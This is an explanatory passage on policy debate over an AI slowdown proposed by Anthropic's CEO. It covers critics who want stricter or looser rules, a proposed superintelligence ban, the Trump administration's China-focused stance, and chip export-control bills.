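Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) reports criticism of Anthropic CEO Amodei's plan. Andrew Yoon of the safety organisation CivAI says that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think that judging models one by one will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. Companies could then continue as dangerously as before, but with official approval.

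Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal rules are in place. A ban that everyone obeyed would remove the transition risk altogether, but it would also leave humanity to deal with every other danger without superintelligent help, a drawback Bostrom emphasised in 2002. A ban would backfire if it covered only the most careful developers, or if cheaper chips eventually let people break it in secret.

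Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes people can build it safely. He hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices to attract staff and customers. He accepts that this works best for a leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks copying them does little to make up for a faster race. But he agrees with Amodei that a federal law should let states pass stricter laws and leave companies liable for the harm they cause.

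Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI likes many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophe was imminent. To test Anthropic's commitment, he says, somebody should write the strong bill that Amodei describes, and Anthropic should say publicly whether it supports it.

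### Critics who want no slowdown

Other critics think the plan itself is dangerous. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies to write the rules and use them to keep others out.

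The first point also applies to the surveillance Bostrom describes, but the problem is much smaller here because a regulator that can delay a model has far less power than one that watches everybody. The second is harder to dismiss, because rules that apply only to the most advanced models would spare small companies at first but could make it very expensive for one of them to catch up.

President Trump objects to slowing AI mainly because of China. In September, two days after Amodei's essay, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The next day he said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong, smart president. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), he sees AI as a contest between the United States and China, and regulation as a threat to the American lead.

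His administration has taken some steps on AI, but none of them limits how fast companies can develop it. An executive order in June gave the government a slightly larger role, and the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to Amodei's outside evaluators. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

Congress may be more willing to act after the Democrats' large victories in the November elections, which give them control from January 2027. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that the result has made safety legislation more likely, and that lawmakers are already negotiating three bills to tighten controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. Anthropic and OpenAI support all three bills, one of which would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

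Those bills matter to the dispute over pace because the American lead over China is short. Amodei estimates in his essay, as reported by Freedom Bunker, that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay uses up an eighth to a quarter of that lead. The extra year or two that Amodei wants would use up all of it, unless China also slowed down or export controls held it back.

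These two ways of gaining time may conflict. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance. Export controls may allow more time for safety research, but they also give China a reason to refuse the agreement that a longer slowdown would require.
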